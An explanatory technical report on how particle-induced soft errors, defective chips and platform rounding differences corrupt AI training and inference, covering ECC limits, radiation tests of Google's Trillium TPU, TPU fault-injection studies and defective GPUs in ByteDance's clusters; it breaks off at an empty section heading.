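# Soft errors, hardware faults and platform differences as causes of failure in deployed AI systems

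## How a computing fault reaches a model's output

A deployed AI model is a large collection of numbers, plus the chips, software and networks that compute with them. The output can change even when the numbers don't, because a particle flips a bit in a chip, a worn circuit multiplies wrongly, or a new compiler version adds numbers in a different order. Computer engineers have dealt with most of these faults for decades. They matter more in AI because training and serving now use thousands of chips at once, so faults that are rare on any one chip happen regularly, and because a neural network nearly always returns output in the expected form, even when the arithmetic behind it was wrong.

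### The numbers inside a model

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns. When an input such as a photograph or a question arrives, the network multiplies it by the weights of one layer after another, and the intermediate results are called activations. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while most activations last a fraction of a second. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights, which is small by today's standards. At 16 bits each, those weights take up about 26 billion bits, any of which can in principle flip.

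Training sets a model's weights in repeated steps, many thousands of them in a large run. In each step, the model makes a prediction, and a formula expresses the difference between the prediction and the right answer as a single number, the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight, and an optimiser adjusts the weights accordingly. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can restart. Large runs divide each step's data among many chips and average their gradients, so a wrong gradient from one chip affects the weights on all of them.

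*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) divides inference, the running of a trained model to get an output, into two stages. In the prefill stage, a language model processes the whole prompt and stores its context in a memory area called the KV cache. In the decode stage, it produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and uses each new token as input for the next. If an error changes a token, the model generates the rest of the output from the wrong text. An error in an activation is gone by the next pass if it changes neither the current token nor the stored context, but an error in a weight recurs at every pass.

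### The layers beneath it

Most AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), and NVIDIA's H100 is a typical data-centre GPU. The H100 stores a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. To use a weight, the processor copies it into a large shared cache, then into a smaller cache near the arithmetic units, and finally into a register. A tensor core, a circuit that multiplies small blocks of matrices, multiplies the weight by an activation and adds the product to a running sum in an accumulator. The processor then writes the result back to memory.

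Software controls how the model runs on the chip. Developers write the model in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, to a kernel, a small program that performs it on the chip. Many kernels come from a numerical library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, and a compiler turns them into machine instructions. The chip, compiler, library and framework together make up the platform. Model conversion means moving a trained model from one framework's file format and operations into another's. When one chip is too small or too slow, a network connects many chips, with short links inside a server and longer ones between servers.

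### Soft errors and defects

A soft error changes a stored or computed bit without damaging the hardware. Often a particle strikes the chip and deposits charge, which turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The disturbance is temporary, but a flipped bit in a stored weight stays flipped until something overwrites it.

A hardware defect is lasting damage or weakness that makes a chip compute wrongly. A permanent defect causes errors whenever a program uses the damaged part in a way that exposes the fault, while an intermittent defect causes them only sometimes, for instance when the chip is hot or busy. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) attributes both kinds to hidden flaws in the silicon, ageing, and aggressive voltage and clock frequency settings. Intermittent defects are harder to diagnose. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of defective GPUs at ByteDance, describes chips that pass general stress tests and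 then fail on particular training data.

### Masked, crashed, detected or silent

Many faults do not affect a model's output because later computation does not depend on the error or absorbs it. This is called masking. An error in a weight has no effect if the weight is multiplied by an activation of zero, and rounding can remove a small error. An image classifier reports the class with the highest score, so an error that leaves the same class on top never reaches the user. Huang and colleagues studied masking in language models by fault injection, which means deliberately changing bits or results, in simulation or on a real chip, to measure the effect. The early and middle layers absorbed much of the disturbance, but the last three or four absorbed less because little computation follows them.

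Other faults make the program crash or hang. Still others trigger a hardware check, and the system records a detected error, which it may be able to repair. The remaining faults cause silent data corruption (SDC), in which the hardware produces a wrong result without any error signal.

A computing fault can make a model's answers wrong without delaying them or leaving an entry in the system log. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) reports a proton-beam experiment in which one run of 100 image classifications was correct for the first 61 images and then returned "bird" for the remaining 39, although none of the images showed a bird. Answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds and the system log stayed empty, so a monitor that watched only those signals would have raised no alarm. The fault outlasted its cause because the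 corrupted state was in a part of the system that nothing refreshed between images.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU, using more than three million simulator-hours. They counted about 25,000 silent corruptions and 28,000 detected errors and hangs, so nearly half of the runs that went wrong gave no sign of it. Their test programs were short and artificial, and real workloads will mask a different share of faults. Infinities and "not a number" results, which software can easily check for, made up about 1% of corrupted values. Half were zeros, and nearly all the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers.

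### What memory protection covers

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds extra bits to stored data so that memory can detect some flipped bits and correct some of those. The simplest related scheme is a single parity bit. If 1011 is stored with a fifth bit, 1, to make the number of ones even, any single flip makes that number odd. This shows that a bit has changed, but not which one. ECC combines several overlapping parity checks, and the pattern of failed checks identifies the flipped bit so the memory controller can flip it back. The usual kind of ECC corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. Three or more flips can go undetected or cause the controller to change a bit that was correct.

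NVIDIA's 2022 white paper on the H100 lists this protection for the high-bandwidth memory, both levels of cache and the registers. A weight stored there is therefore fairly safe from single bit flips, but there is little margin for larger errors. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPU memories set aside 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, while some failures in practice corrupt 4 bytes in one such block.

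ECC does not detect errors in arithmetic, because it compares data with check bits that the hardware computed when the data came in, and the result of a multiplication is a new number with no earlier check bits. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, trace how such an error spreads on an H100. A particle flips a bit of the running sum inside a tensor core. The tensor core then outputs a valid but wrong integer, which the caches and memory store with matching check bits, so ECC preserves the wrong number from then on.

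One way to check arithmetic is to run everything twice and compare the results, which doubles the computation. Outvoting a wrong result takes three runs. Matrix multiplication can be checked with less computation. If C = AB, then A(Bx) must equal Cx for every vector x, and for n-by-n matrices computing both sides takes on the order of n² operations, while the ordinary product takes n³. Napolean and colleagues built a check of this kind for 8-bit integers. It took 49% as long as the multiplication itself for matrices 16,384 wide, and 11% as long at 65,536. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that this approach relies on the operation being linear, and that many operations in a model are not.

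### One flipped bit

How much harm a flip does depends on which bit it hits, and the number format decides what each bit is worth. A number format is the way a number is stored in bits, which sets its range and precision. Much of AI runs in bf16 (bfloat16), a 16-bit format from Google with 1 sign bit s, 8 exponent bits e and 7 fraction bits m. For ordinary values,

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

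where 1.m is a binary number from 1 up to just under 2. The number 0.5 is 2^−1 × 1.0, so its exponent field holds 126, which is 01111110 in binary. These are some of its neighbours one flip away:

| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | about 0.504 |
| highest fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
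| sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
| second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

Ko and colleagues give a general rule for how much a bit flip changes a floating-point value. A flipped fraction bit changes the value by at most half its size, and a flipped sign bit changes it by exactly twice its size. Flipping exponent bit p, counting from 0 at the low end, multiplies or divides the value by 2^(2^p), which is 2^128 for the top bit. An exponent flip from 1 to 0 shrinks the value towards zero, so the error can't exceed the original value, but the error from a flip from 0 to 1 can be many times larger.

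In 0.5, six of the eight exponent bits are 1, and flipping any of those shrinks the number. But the top exponent bit is 0 in every value between −2 and 2, a range that includes most weights in a trained network. Most weights therefore have one bit in sixteen whose flip is catastrophic. A layer adds up many products of weights and activations, and a single term near 10^38 makes the others negligible. If the sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold, about 3.4 × 10^38, it becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and further arithmetic on a NaN also gives NaN.

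The largest error a single bit flip can cause depends on the number format. The 32-bit format fp32 has the same 8 exponent bits as bf16 and the same worst case. The 16-bit format fp16 has only 5 exponent bits, so flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768. In an 8-bit integer, one flip changes the value by at most 128 of its 256 levels.

A single bit flip is a reasonable model of a particle strike on one memory cell, but it fits a defective chip less well. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, single flips made up less than 40% of the corruptions that changed some bits but still left an ordinary number, and exponent bits flipped least often.

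### Healthy chips that disagree

Two machines can also give different results with nothing wrong in either. A bf16 number has 8 significant binary digits, the 7 stored ones and the leading 1. Between 256 and 512 that leaves only the even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which is 256. Adding another 1 changes nothing. If the two ones meet first, the result is different:

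(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

*CertiSum* (2026) states the principle as fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), where fl is the rounded result and δ is a relative error no larger than a constant set by the number format. For bf16, that constant is 2^−8, or about 0.4%. The size of δ depends on the two numbers being added, so changing the order of additions may change the final bits. Matrix units usually keep their running sums in fp32, which makes the discrepancies much smaller but does not eliminate them. Because fp32 has 24 significant bits, the same example needs 16,777,216 in place of 256.

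A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial results, rather than adding from left to right. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes the order of addition inside the tensor core's smallest blocks, which the tensor core fixes, from the order above that level, which software fixes. A new library version can change the order. So can the batch size, the number of requests the chip handles together, because the library picks kernels by the shape of the data. Some kernels also let lanes add to a shared total as they finish, so the order can vary from one run to the next.

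Different types of chip differ in the arithmetic itself. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that successive generations of NVIDIA tensor cores round their internal sums in different ways, which are not officially documented. A chip can compute a × b + c with one instruction that rounds once, or with two that round twice, and Donaghy and colleagues observe that compilers choose differently for different hardware. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

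Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means getting the same bits every time on the same machine in the same environment, from reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on every kind of hardware. A framework's "deterministic mode" offers only determinism. A difference in the last bits usually has no visible effect, but when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and the outputs of the two runs then diverge from that token on.

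### Small rates, many chips

If each chip suffers r events per hour on average, N chips together suffer N × r, and the mean time between events is 1/(N r). Ko and colleagues cite a run in which Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs for 54 days. Memory errors that ECC could not correct interrupted the run 72 times, or once every 18 hours on average. This gives r = 1/(16,384 × 18), or about 3.4 errors per million hours for each GPU. At that rate, a single GPU would have such an error about every 34 years, an eight-GPU server about every four years, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs about every three hours.

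The calculation treats all chips as alike. That is reasonable for particle strikes, and beam tests such as those on Google's AI chips can supply the rate. Defects, however, affect only a few chips. Large operators have reported that about 1 processor in 1,000 produces silent corruptions. Dimitris Gizopoulos, a computer architect at the University of Athens, explains in a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today that this figure, which is commonly misread, is the share of chips that are defective. How often a defective chip computes something wrong depends on the programs it runs and its operating conditions, and nobody has published that rate.

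The share of bad chips, p, still gives the probability that a job on N chips includes at least one, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1/1,000, that is 0.8% for a server with eight chips and 63% for a job on 1,000. A 2025 post on Meta's engineering blog puts bit flips from soft errors at one fault per million devices and silent corruption at one per thousand. Neither figure has a unit of time, so they are safer to read as shares than as rates. For the same Llama 3 run, Altenbernd and colleagues cite six incidents of silent corruption, which include only those that somebody noticed.

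### Telling the sources apart

Radiation, defects, platform differences and network faults can all cause a bad answer or a failed run, and the most direct way to tell them apart is to repeat the computation. Deterministic replay repeats it with the same data, software, random numbers and order of addition, so that healthy hardware must give identical bits. After a soft error, a replay from clean data gives the right result on the same chip. A chip with a permanent defect gives the same wrong result again, while a different chip gives the right one. A chip with an intermittent defect may pass the replay and fail the next day.

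Two platforms can give different results for the same computation, even when each reproduces its own result every time. There is no faulty chip to replace, and often no single correct answer, since both results may lie within the rounding error of their format. Engineers have to decide how much difference they can accept.

Network faults usually affect whether and when data arrives more than what it contains. NVIDIA's NVLink, which connects GPUs, detects damaged packets and resends them, so a poor link tends to cause delays. Corrupted data can still get through on paths without such a check. In synchronous training, where chips wait for one another's gradients before the next step, one slow or broken link can hold up thousands of chips that are computing correctly.

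## Radiation tests of Google's AI chips

Engineers can produce particle strikes on demand by running a chip in the beam of a particle accelerator. They count the wrong results and calculate how often the same faults would occur in a data centre, an aircraft or a satellite. In 2025 Google published such a test of Trillium, the sixth generation of its tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Google wants to know whether it can run TPUs in orbit. University groups have also irradiated TPUs, and have studied in more detail how a strike changes a model's output.

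### How a particle flips a bit

Chips represent bits as small amounts of electric charge. When a fast charged particle crosses the silicon, it knocks electrons loose, leaving a track of free electrons and positively charged gaps called "holes". If a memory cell collects enough of this charge, it switches to the opposite value. In a logic circuit, the charge produces a short pulse of current, which causes an error only if a register stores the circuit's value during the pulse.

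A heavy ion, such as an iron nucleus, strongly ionises the silicon along its whole path, and a single ion can flip several neighbouring bits. A proton ionises the silicon much more weakly. It usually flips a bit only when it hits an atomic nucleus in the chip and the fragments leave a dense track of ionisation. A neutron has no charge, so it can flip a bit only through such a collision. Most protons and neutrons pass through a chip without hitting a nucleus.

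Radiation also damages chips gradually. Ionising particles leave charge trapped in the chip's insulating layers, and over the years this changes how the transistors switch, until some no longer work properly. The total ionising dose is the radiation energy the chip has absorbed per unit of mass, measured in rads, where one rad is 0.01 joule per kilogram. A chip that tolerates a large dose can still suffer many soft errors, because a single particle can flip a bit even on the first day in orbit. A radiation test therefore has to measure both the dose a chip tolerates and how often it suffers soft errors.

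### From sea level to orbit

Cosmic rays collide with air molecules high in the atmosphere and produce neutrons, most of which the air absorbs on the way down. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, put the sea-level flux at 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. The flux is a few hundred times higher at an airliner's cruising altitude.

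In October 2025 a flight-control malfunction injured at least 15 people on an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to New Jersey. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and airlines temporarily grounded more than 6,000 aircraft. TRIUMF (2025), Canada's particle accelerator centre, notes that some experts doubt this explanation because solar monitors recorded no intense event that day. Such disputes are hard to settle because a soft error leaves no physical damage to examine.

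The radiation that gets through a satellite's shielding in low Earth orbit is mainly protons and galactic cosmic rays, which include heavy ions. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) estimates a dose of about 150 rad a year in Google's proposed orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium. In the paper's beam tests, one rad corresponded to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre. At that conversion, 150 rad a year is about 135,000 protons per square centimetre per hour, or 10,000 times the neutron flux at sea level. The particles in orbit have a different mix of types and energies from those in the beam, so this comparison is meaningful only to an order of magnitude.

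Beams compress these exposures into minutes. ChipIR, a neutron facility at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England, delivers about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. One minute there equals 1,844 years of natural exposure, as Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, calculate. From the beam results, engineers work out a cross-section σ:

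σ = N / Φ

N is the number of errors and Φ is the fluence, the total number of particles per square centimetre. The cross-section is an area, which can be thought of as the size of the target a particle must hit to cause an error. Multiplying it by the flux in the field gives the error rate there. This scaling works only if strikes act one at a time, as they do in nature. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues kept errors below one per 1,000 program runs so that two strikes would rarely fall in the same run.

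### The Trillium test

The Trillium results were the first published for a high-performance AI accelerator of this kind. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested the chip with 67 MeV protons from a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. The chip ran at full power in a standard TPU system with its heatsinks on, so the beam had to come from below, through metal and circuit board. The protons lost energy passing through these layers and reached the silicon with a range of energies below 67 MeV.

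The team ran memory tests, arithmetic tests that made little use of the memory, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The memory tests logged errors and kept running. The other programs stopped at the first significant error, so the team could record the radiation dose the chip received before each failure.

Trillium tolerated accumulated dose well. A five-year mission would deliver about 750 rad. The high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, which is about 13 years' worth, and all other tests kept working up to 15,000 rad, or a century's worth, though the team took only one chip that far. Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, called the chips "surprisingly radiation-hard". That is a fair description of the dose results, but soft errors were much more frequent. These are the rates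 for the TPU itself, scaled to 150 rad a year:

| Event | Dose per event | Events per chip per year | Interval among 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent corruption in a transformer workload | about 17 rad | about 9 | 6 minutes |
| Uncorrectable memory error | about 44 rad | about 3.4 | 15 minutes |
| Chip crash | about 5,000 rad | about 0.03 | 29 hours |

The dose per silent error varied from 14.4 to 20 rad with the workload. At 17 rad, the cross-section is about 7.5 × 10^−9 cm², so about 134 million protons crossed each square centimetre of the chip for every silent error. The memory figure is an average over 203 events.

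Most of the silent errors came from the processor's logic and its on-chip SRAM, the fast memory beside the arithmetic units. The evidence is that the programs produced wrong data while the high-bandwidth memory reported no uncorrectable errors. The team could not count the bit flips that ECC repaired, because the memory's firmware reports them only above a threshold the manufacturer sets.

In the server that feeds the TPU, the processor crashed or rebooted once per 450 rad and the memory caused a crash once per 400 rad. Together, these rates would mean one crash per server about every 17 months in orbit.

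### What the error rate means for inference and training

At 150 rad a year and one silent corruption per 17 rad, a chip has 8.8 silent corruptions a year, or one per 3.6 million seconds of computing. If each inference takes one second, one in 3.6 million is corrupted. The range of 14.4 to 20 rad per corruption gives one in 3.0 to 4.2 million. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues round this to about one in 3 million and consider it probably acceptable for inference.

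For most uses that seems right, since models give wrong answers far more often for other reasons. But large language models run on several chips and take longer than a second to write an answer. An answer that occupies eight chips for a minute takes 480 chip-seconds, so at the same rate about one in 7,500 such answers would include a corruption.

The estimate also assumes that each event spoils only one inference. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, one corrupted state spoiled 39 inferences in a row before a scheduled reload ended the observation. Google's programs stopped at the first significant error, so the Trillium test did not measure how long a corruption lasts. Accounting for masking would lower the estimate, because some of the corruptions that stopped the test would have left a user's answer unchanged, but the test did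 not measure how many.

Silent corruption is a harder problem in training. At one event per 3.6 million seconds per chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have one about every six minutes, and averaging gradients across the chips can spread the error to all of them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much this would harm a training run and how well countermeasures would work.

Detected errors may be the more immediate obstacle. In Meta's Llama 3 run, on the ground, uncorrectable memory errors occurred at a rate of about one per GPU every 34 years. A Trillium chip in orbit would have one about every three and a half months. If every such error stopped the job, a run on 10,000 chips would stop about four times an hour. Restarting a large job takes minutes, so the run would make little progress unless it could replace the affected chip without restarting.

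The same cross-section gives a rough error rate at ground level, because fast neutrons and fast protons upset chips at broadly similar rates. Multiplying 7.5 × 10^−9 cm² by 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour gives one silent corruption per chip in about 1,200 years. Ten thousand chips at sea level would have one about every six weeks. These corruptions are rare enough for defective chips to matter as much as particle strikes, or more.

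Several researchers are more cautious than Google about computing in orbit. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from satellites already flying, describes orbital data centres as "visions or reported plans" and lists radiation tolerance among the unsolved problems, with cooling, launch cost and hardware replacement. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) cites earlier work that found two commercial AI chips, Intel's Myriad X and Google's small Edge TPU, suitable only for short missions in low orbit. Neither finding contradicts the Trillium measurements. The two small chips are different products, and Google also planned for low orbit. However, Google's test beam contained only protons, so the effect of heavy ions on Trillium is unknown.

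On Earth, technicians replace failed TPUs by hand at low cost. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't possible in orbit, and the simplest solution they offer is to launch spare chips.

### Wrong numbers in rectangles

The Trillium test counted errors but did not examine the pattern of wrong numbers they produced. Researchers usually study how soft errors affect models by injecting faults in software, most often by flipping a single bit in a single number. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Coelho, Sadati and colleagues, 2026) reports that real particle strikes on TPUs instead produced wrong numbers that filled rectangular regions of a layer's output. The researchers exposed TPUs to neutrons, protons and heavy ions in amounts equal to 104 million years on the ground and more than 1,000 years in space.

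The design of a TPU suggests why. A TPU multiplies matrices in a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours at every clock tick. Each entry of the product C = AB is a sum:

c_ij = a_i1 b_1j + a_i2 b_2j + … + a_in b_nj

Every entry of row i depends on the number a_i1, so the array reads it once and passes it from unit to unit. If a strike changes a_i1 before it enters the array, every entry of row i that the array is computing will be wrong. A bit flip in one running sum corrupts one entry, while a fault in circuits that several rows share can corrupt a block of entries.

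GPUs have a similar weakness. They run threads in groups of 32 under a common scheduler, and a particle strike on the scheduler can corrupt all 32 results. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues put two older NVIDIA GPUs, the K40 and V100, in neutron beams while the chips ran image-recognition networks. They then tried to reproduce the results by injecting faults in software into YOLOv3, a network that locates objects in pictures. In the beam, YOLOv3 misdetected objects 8.66 times as often as the team had predicted from single-bit flips. When the team instead replaced the results of a whole group of threads, the prediction came close to the beam measurement. Safety estimates based on single-bit flips may therefore be far too optimistic.

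In the same experiments, ECC on the GPU's caches and registers cut total errors by a factor of about ten, but it didn't reduce critical errors, those that changed what the network detected. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute the critical errors to parts of the GPU that ECC doesn't cover.

Coelho and colleagues used their rectangles to build a fault injector called TPU-FI. In a thesis on the tool, *Reliability analysis of deep learning accelerators via software-level fault injection*, Sadati Seyedmahaleh (2025) explains that it works inside the kernels of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, so researchers can corrupt a layer's output while the rest of the model runs as usual. TPU-FI's predicted failure rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average. If the beam tests gave a rate of 100 failures per billion hours, a typical prediction would be between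 about 60 and 170. TPU-FI is accurate enough to compare designs and costs far less than beam time.

The team then injected 6 million faults. The most vulnerable layers were fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input, and convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image. The same kind of fault spread through the model differently depending on the input, especially in models that use attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate each part of an input to the others. A test with only a few images could therefore easily miss the harmful cases.

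### Which TPUs the university groups tested

The thesis identifies the chips behind TPU-FI as Google TPUs. They were most likely Coral Edge TPUs, because Bruno Loureiro Coelho and Paolo Rech, who both worked on *Thinking Inside the Box*, had already irradiated Coral chips at ChipIR for their 2025 study of vision transformers. Coral is a small accelerator for devices such as cameras and drones. It draws at most 2 watts, computes in 8-bit integers, and has no error protection on its input buffers, so its error rates can't be used as estimates of Trillium's. The rectangular pattern is more likely to apply to Trillium, since both chips multiply matrices in systolic arrays.

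*Reliability of Google's Tensor Processing Units for Embedded Applications* describes neutron tests of Coral with eight image networks. Most errors changed the output values only slightly and did not change the classification or detection. Coral's use of 8-bit integers probably helps, because it limits how large an error one bit flip can cause.

In the 2025 study, Coelho and colleagues ran six vision transformers on Coral for more than 266 hours of beam time. A model with 16 attention heads, the units that compare parts of the image, had five times the error rate of one with 8 heads, while making the heads larger had little effect. The layers containing these heads had the most errors, but errors were most likely to change the final answer when they occurred in the patch embedding. This first step cuts the image into squares and converts each square into numbers, which the rest of the model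 depends on.

The 2025 study measured how often complete models produced wrong output under the beam, and the model that used convolutions in its patch embedding had the lowest error rate of the six. TPU-FI found that convolutional layers are among the most vulnerable, but it measured how often an error changes the prediction once it has occurred. Both results can be true because a type of layer may have few errors even if those errors are likely to change the prediction.

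### Tracing a strike to a wrong prediction

A beam test shows which outputs go wrong when particles hit a chip, but not what happens inside it. Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Anatomy of a Misprediction*, a paper for the supercomputing conference SC 2026. They exposed TPUs to neutron and proton beams to represent conditions on the ground and in orbit. They also simulated the hardware at register-transfer level, which describes each register and the logic between registers. Such a simulation can flip a chosen bit and record the pattern of wrong numbers that leaves the chip's processing array. Software fault injection can then place that pattern in a complete AI model and check whether the prediction changes.

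By linking the three methods, the team identified error patterns that lead to mispredictions and traced them to their sources in the hardware. HiCREST (2026), an Italian computing laboratory that took part, presents the work as a basis for reducing radiation errors in AI hardware. If a small set of circuits causes most of the harmful errors, designers can limit protection to those circuits.

Detailed simulation is slow, which limits how many faults researchers can trace. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that traces transient faults from a systolic array to the model's output without the heavy instrumentation such simulations usually need.

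### AI chips already in orbit

AI has run on satellites for several years. The European Space Agency's Φsat-1 used it to discard cloudy images before sending the rest to the ground, and commercial computers from HPE have operated on the International Space Station. Li and colleagues report three case studies from orbit, two of them on the satellites BUPT-1 and BUPT-2. On BUPT-1, heat and available energy limited computing. In another case, overheating kept interrupting a model that works with images and text, so the system had to be able to save its state and resume. Li and colleagues measured thermal and operational problems but give no rate of silent corruption.

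There seems to be no public count of silent errors in AI chips in orbit to check the beam estimates against. These errors are hard to count because someone has to know the right answer. For example, a satellite that discards cloudy images to save bandwidth also discards any clear image it wrongly classifies as cloudy, so no one can find the mistake later. Beals announced two prototype satellites that could help by testing TPUs in space. Google is building them with the company Planet, and they are due for launch by early 2027.

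Most evidence so far comes from beams and radiation sources on the ground, and results from different laboratories are hard to compare. *Space AI* (2025) cites a dose test in which NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a small GPU computer, kept working under moderate radiation but performed noticeably worse. NASA has tested low-power AI accelerators with protons and heavy ions, and describes its method as a first step towards a baseline test for such chips.

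### What protection costs

Protecting memory adds the least overhead. *From Components to Architecture* (Rogenmoser, 2026) presents an ECC design that stores each 32-bit word as 39 bits, 22% more. A "scrubber" circuit continuously reads the memory and corrects single bit flips before a second can occur in the same word.

Logic takes more resources to protect. The standard method is lockstep, in which two or three processor cores run the same program simultaneously and hardware compares their results. In Rogenmoser's 12-core chip, the cores did 1.88 times as much work running independently as they did in pairs, and 2.81 times as much as in groups of three. The chip can switch between these modes. The switching hardware adds an overhead of about 1% or less if software handles recovery, and 8 to 9% with a dedicated recovery circuit.

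Switching suits a satellite because its tasks differ in importance. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) applies the idea to a neural-network accelerator, and notes that a satellite analysing pictures of the Earth can tolerate an occasional wrong output in return for speed. Another option is to protect only the most sensitive circuits. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm’s Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) found that duplicating a few blocks and hardening storage cells in others would make this small AI accelerator meet the strictest car-safety standard, but add 38% to its chip area.

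Redundancy in orbit also requires launching and powering extra hardware. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that if launch prices fall to $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life. US data centres spend roughly $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt a year on electricity. Running every inference twice would raise the launch cost per useful kilowatt to about $1,620, using up much of the margin in Google's economic case.

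Rerunning only the corrupted inferences would take about nine seconds of computing time per chip per year at the Trillium rate, but finding them would take more. The check that Napolean and colleagues built for GPUs, for example, adds computing time to every matrix multiplication and covers only part of a model's arithmetic. A rerun also has to start from clean data, in case the flipped bit is in a stored weight.

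## Defective GPUs in ByteDance's training clusters

Unlike a soft error, a defect remains until someone replaces the chip. Google and Facebook (now Meta) drew attention to this problem in 2021. Google's *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described "mercurial" processor cores that passed the manufacturer's tests but later occasionally computed wrong results without any error signal. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines. Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines over more than 18 months and found hundreds of faulty processors. In one case, it traced missing rows in a data-processing job's output to a single wrong computation.

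Those reports concerned ordinary processors (CPUs), but AI chips have the same problem. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 in every million of Google's chips silently corrupt data, whatever the type of chip. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across eleven computing platforms, and it is a lower bound because Google's tests don't expose every defect.

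Google has published how often its defective chips go wrong, a figure that Gizopoulos complained nobody publishes. It checked 1% of the running time of thousands of training jobs and counted the errors from AI accelerators it knew to be defective. The median defective chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked computing, or about one every 45 days. A typical defective chip is therefore hard to find because it computes correctly nearly all the time.

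*SDCs in the Wild*, presented in July 2026 at the operating-systems conference OSDI, examines defective GPUs in language-model training. Researchers from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University studied 23 GPUs with confirmed silent data corruption. Thirteen were found because they disrupted training runs. The other ten failed numerical checks when engineers used production workloads as a test. The sample is small and comes from one company, so its percentages may not hold for other GPUs or models.

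### When the faults appeared

New GPUs at ByteDance go through burn-in, a period of heavy test load before they join a cluster. Burn-in exposed 25% of the faults, or about six of the 23 defective chips. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of use and 10% within six months. The remaining 40%, about nine chips, appeared around a year after deployment.

Once a GPU began to miscalculate, its error rate usually rose. The researchers conclude that the chips wore out in use. The vendor's analysis suggests that sustained heavy computing puts electrical stress on the arithmetic circuits and gradually changes their resistance until some results are wrong.

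Google's data are consistent with the same timing but only partly with the same cause. On one widely used server platform, a few days of testing before the first workload found only 12% of the defective machines. Mitra and colleagues attribute the defects to manufacturing. Some chips leave the factory with flaws that its tests miss, and others have flaws that get worse early in their working life. They think ordinary ageing is an unlikely cause because the chips fail long before the end of their expected life.

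Some of the chips in ByteDance's late cases may have been flawed from the start. Engineers record a fault when they notice it, and a flaw can go unnoticed until a job runs a kernel on inputs that expose it. Failing a test that a chip once passed is better evidence that the chip has changed. Google sends a small, hand-picked share of its defective chips back to vendors for analysis, and 29% of those failed tests they had previously passed. The vendors could not reproduce any fault in another 36%.

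Nine chips are too few to determine the cause. In either case, operators have to keep testing chips for as long as they use them. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance and runs much shorter tests alongside normal work.

### What set the faults off

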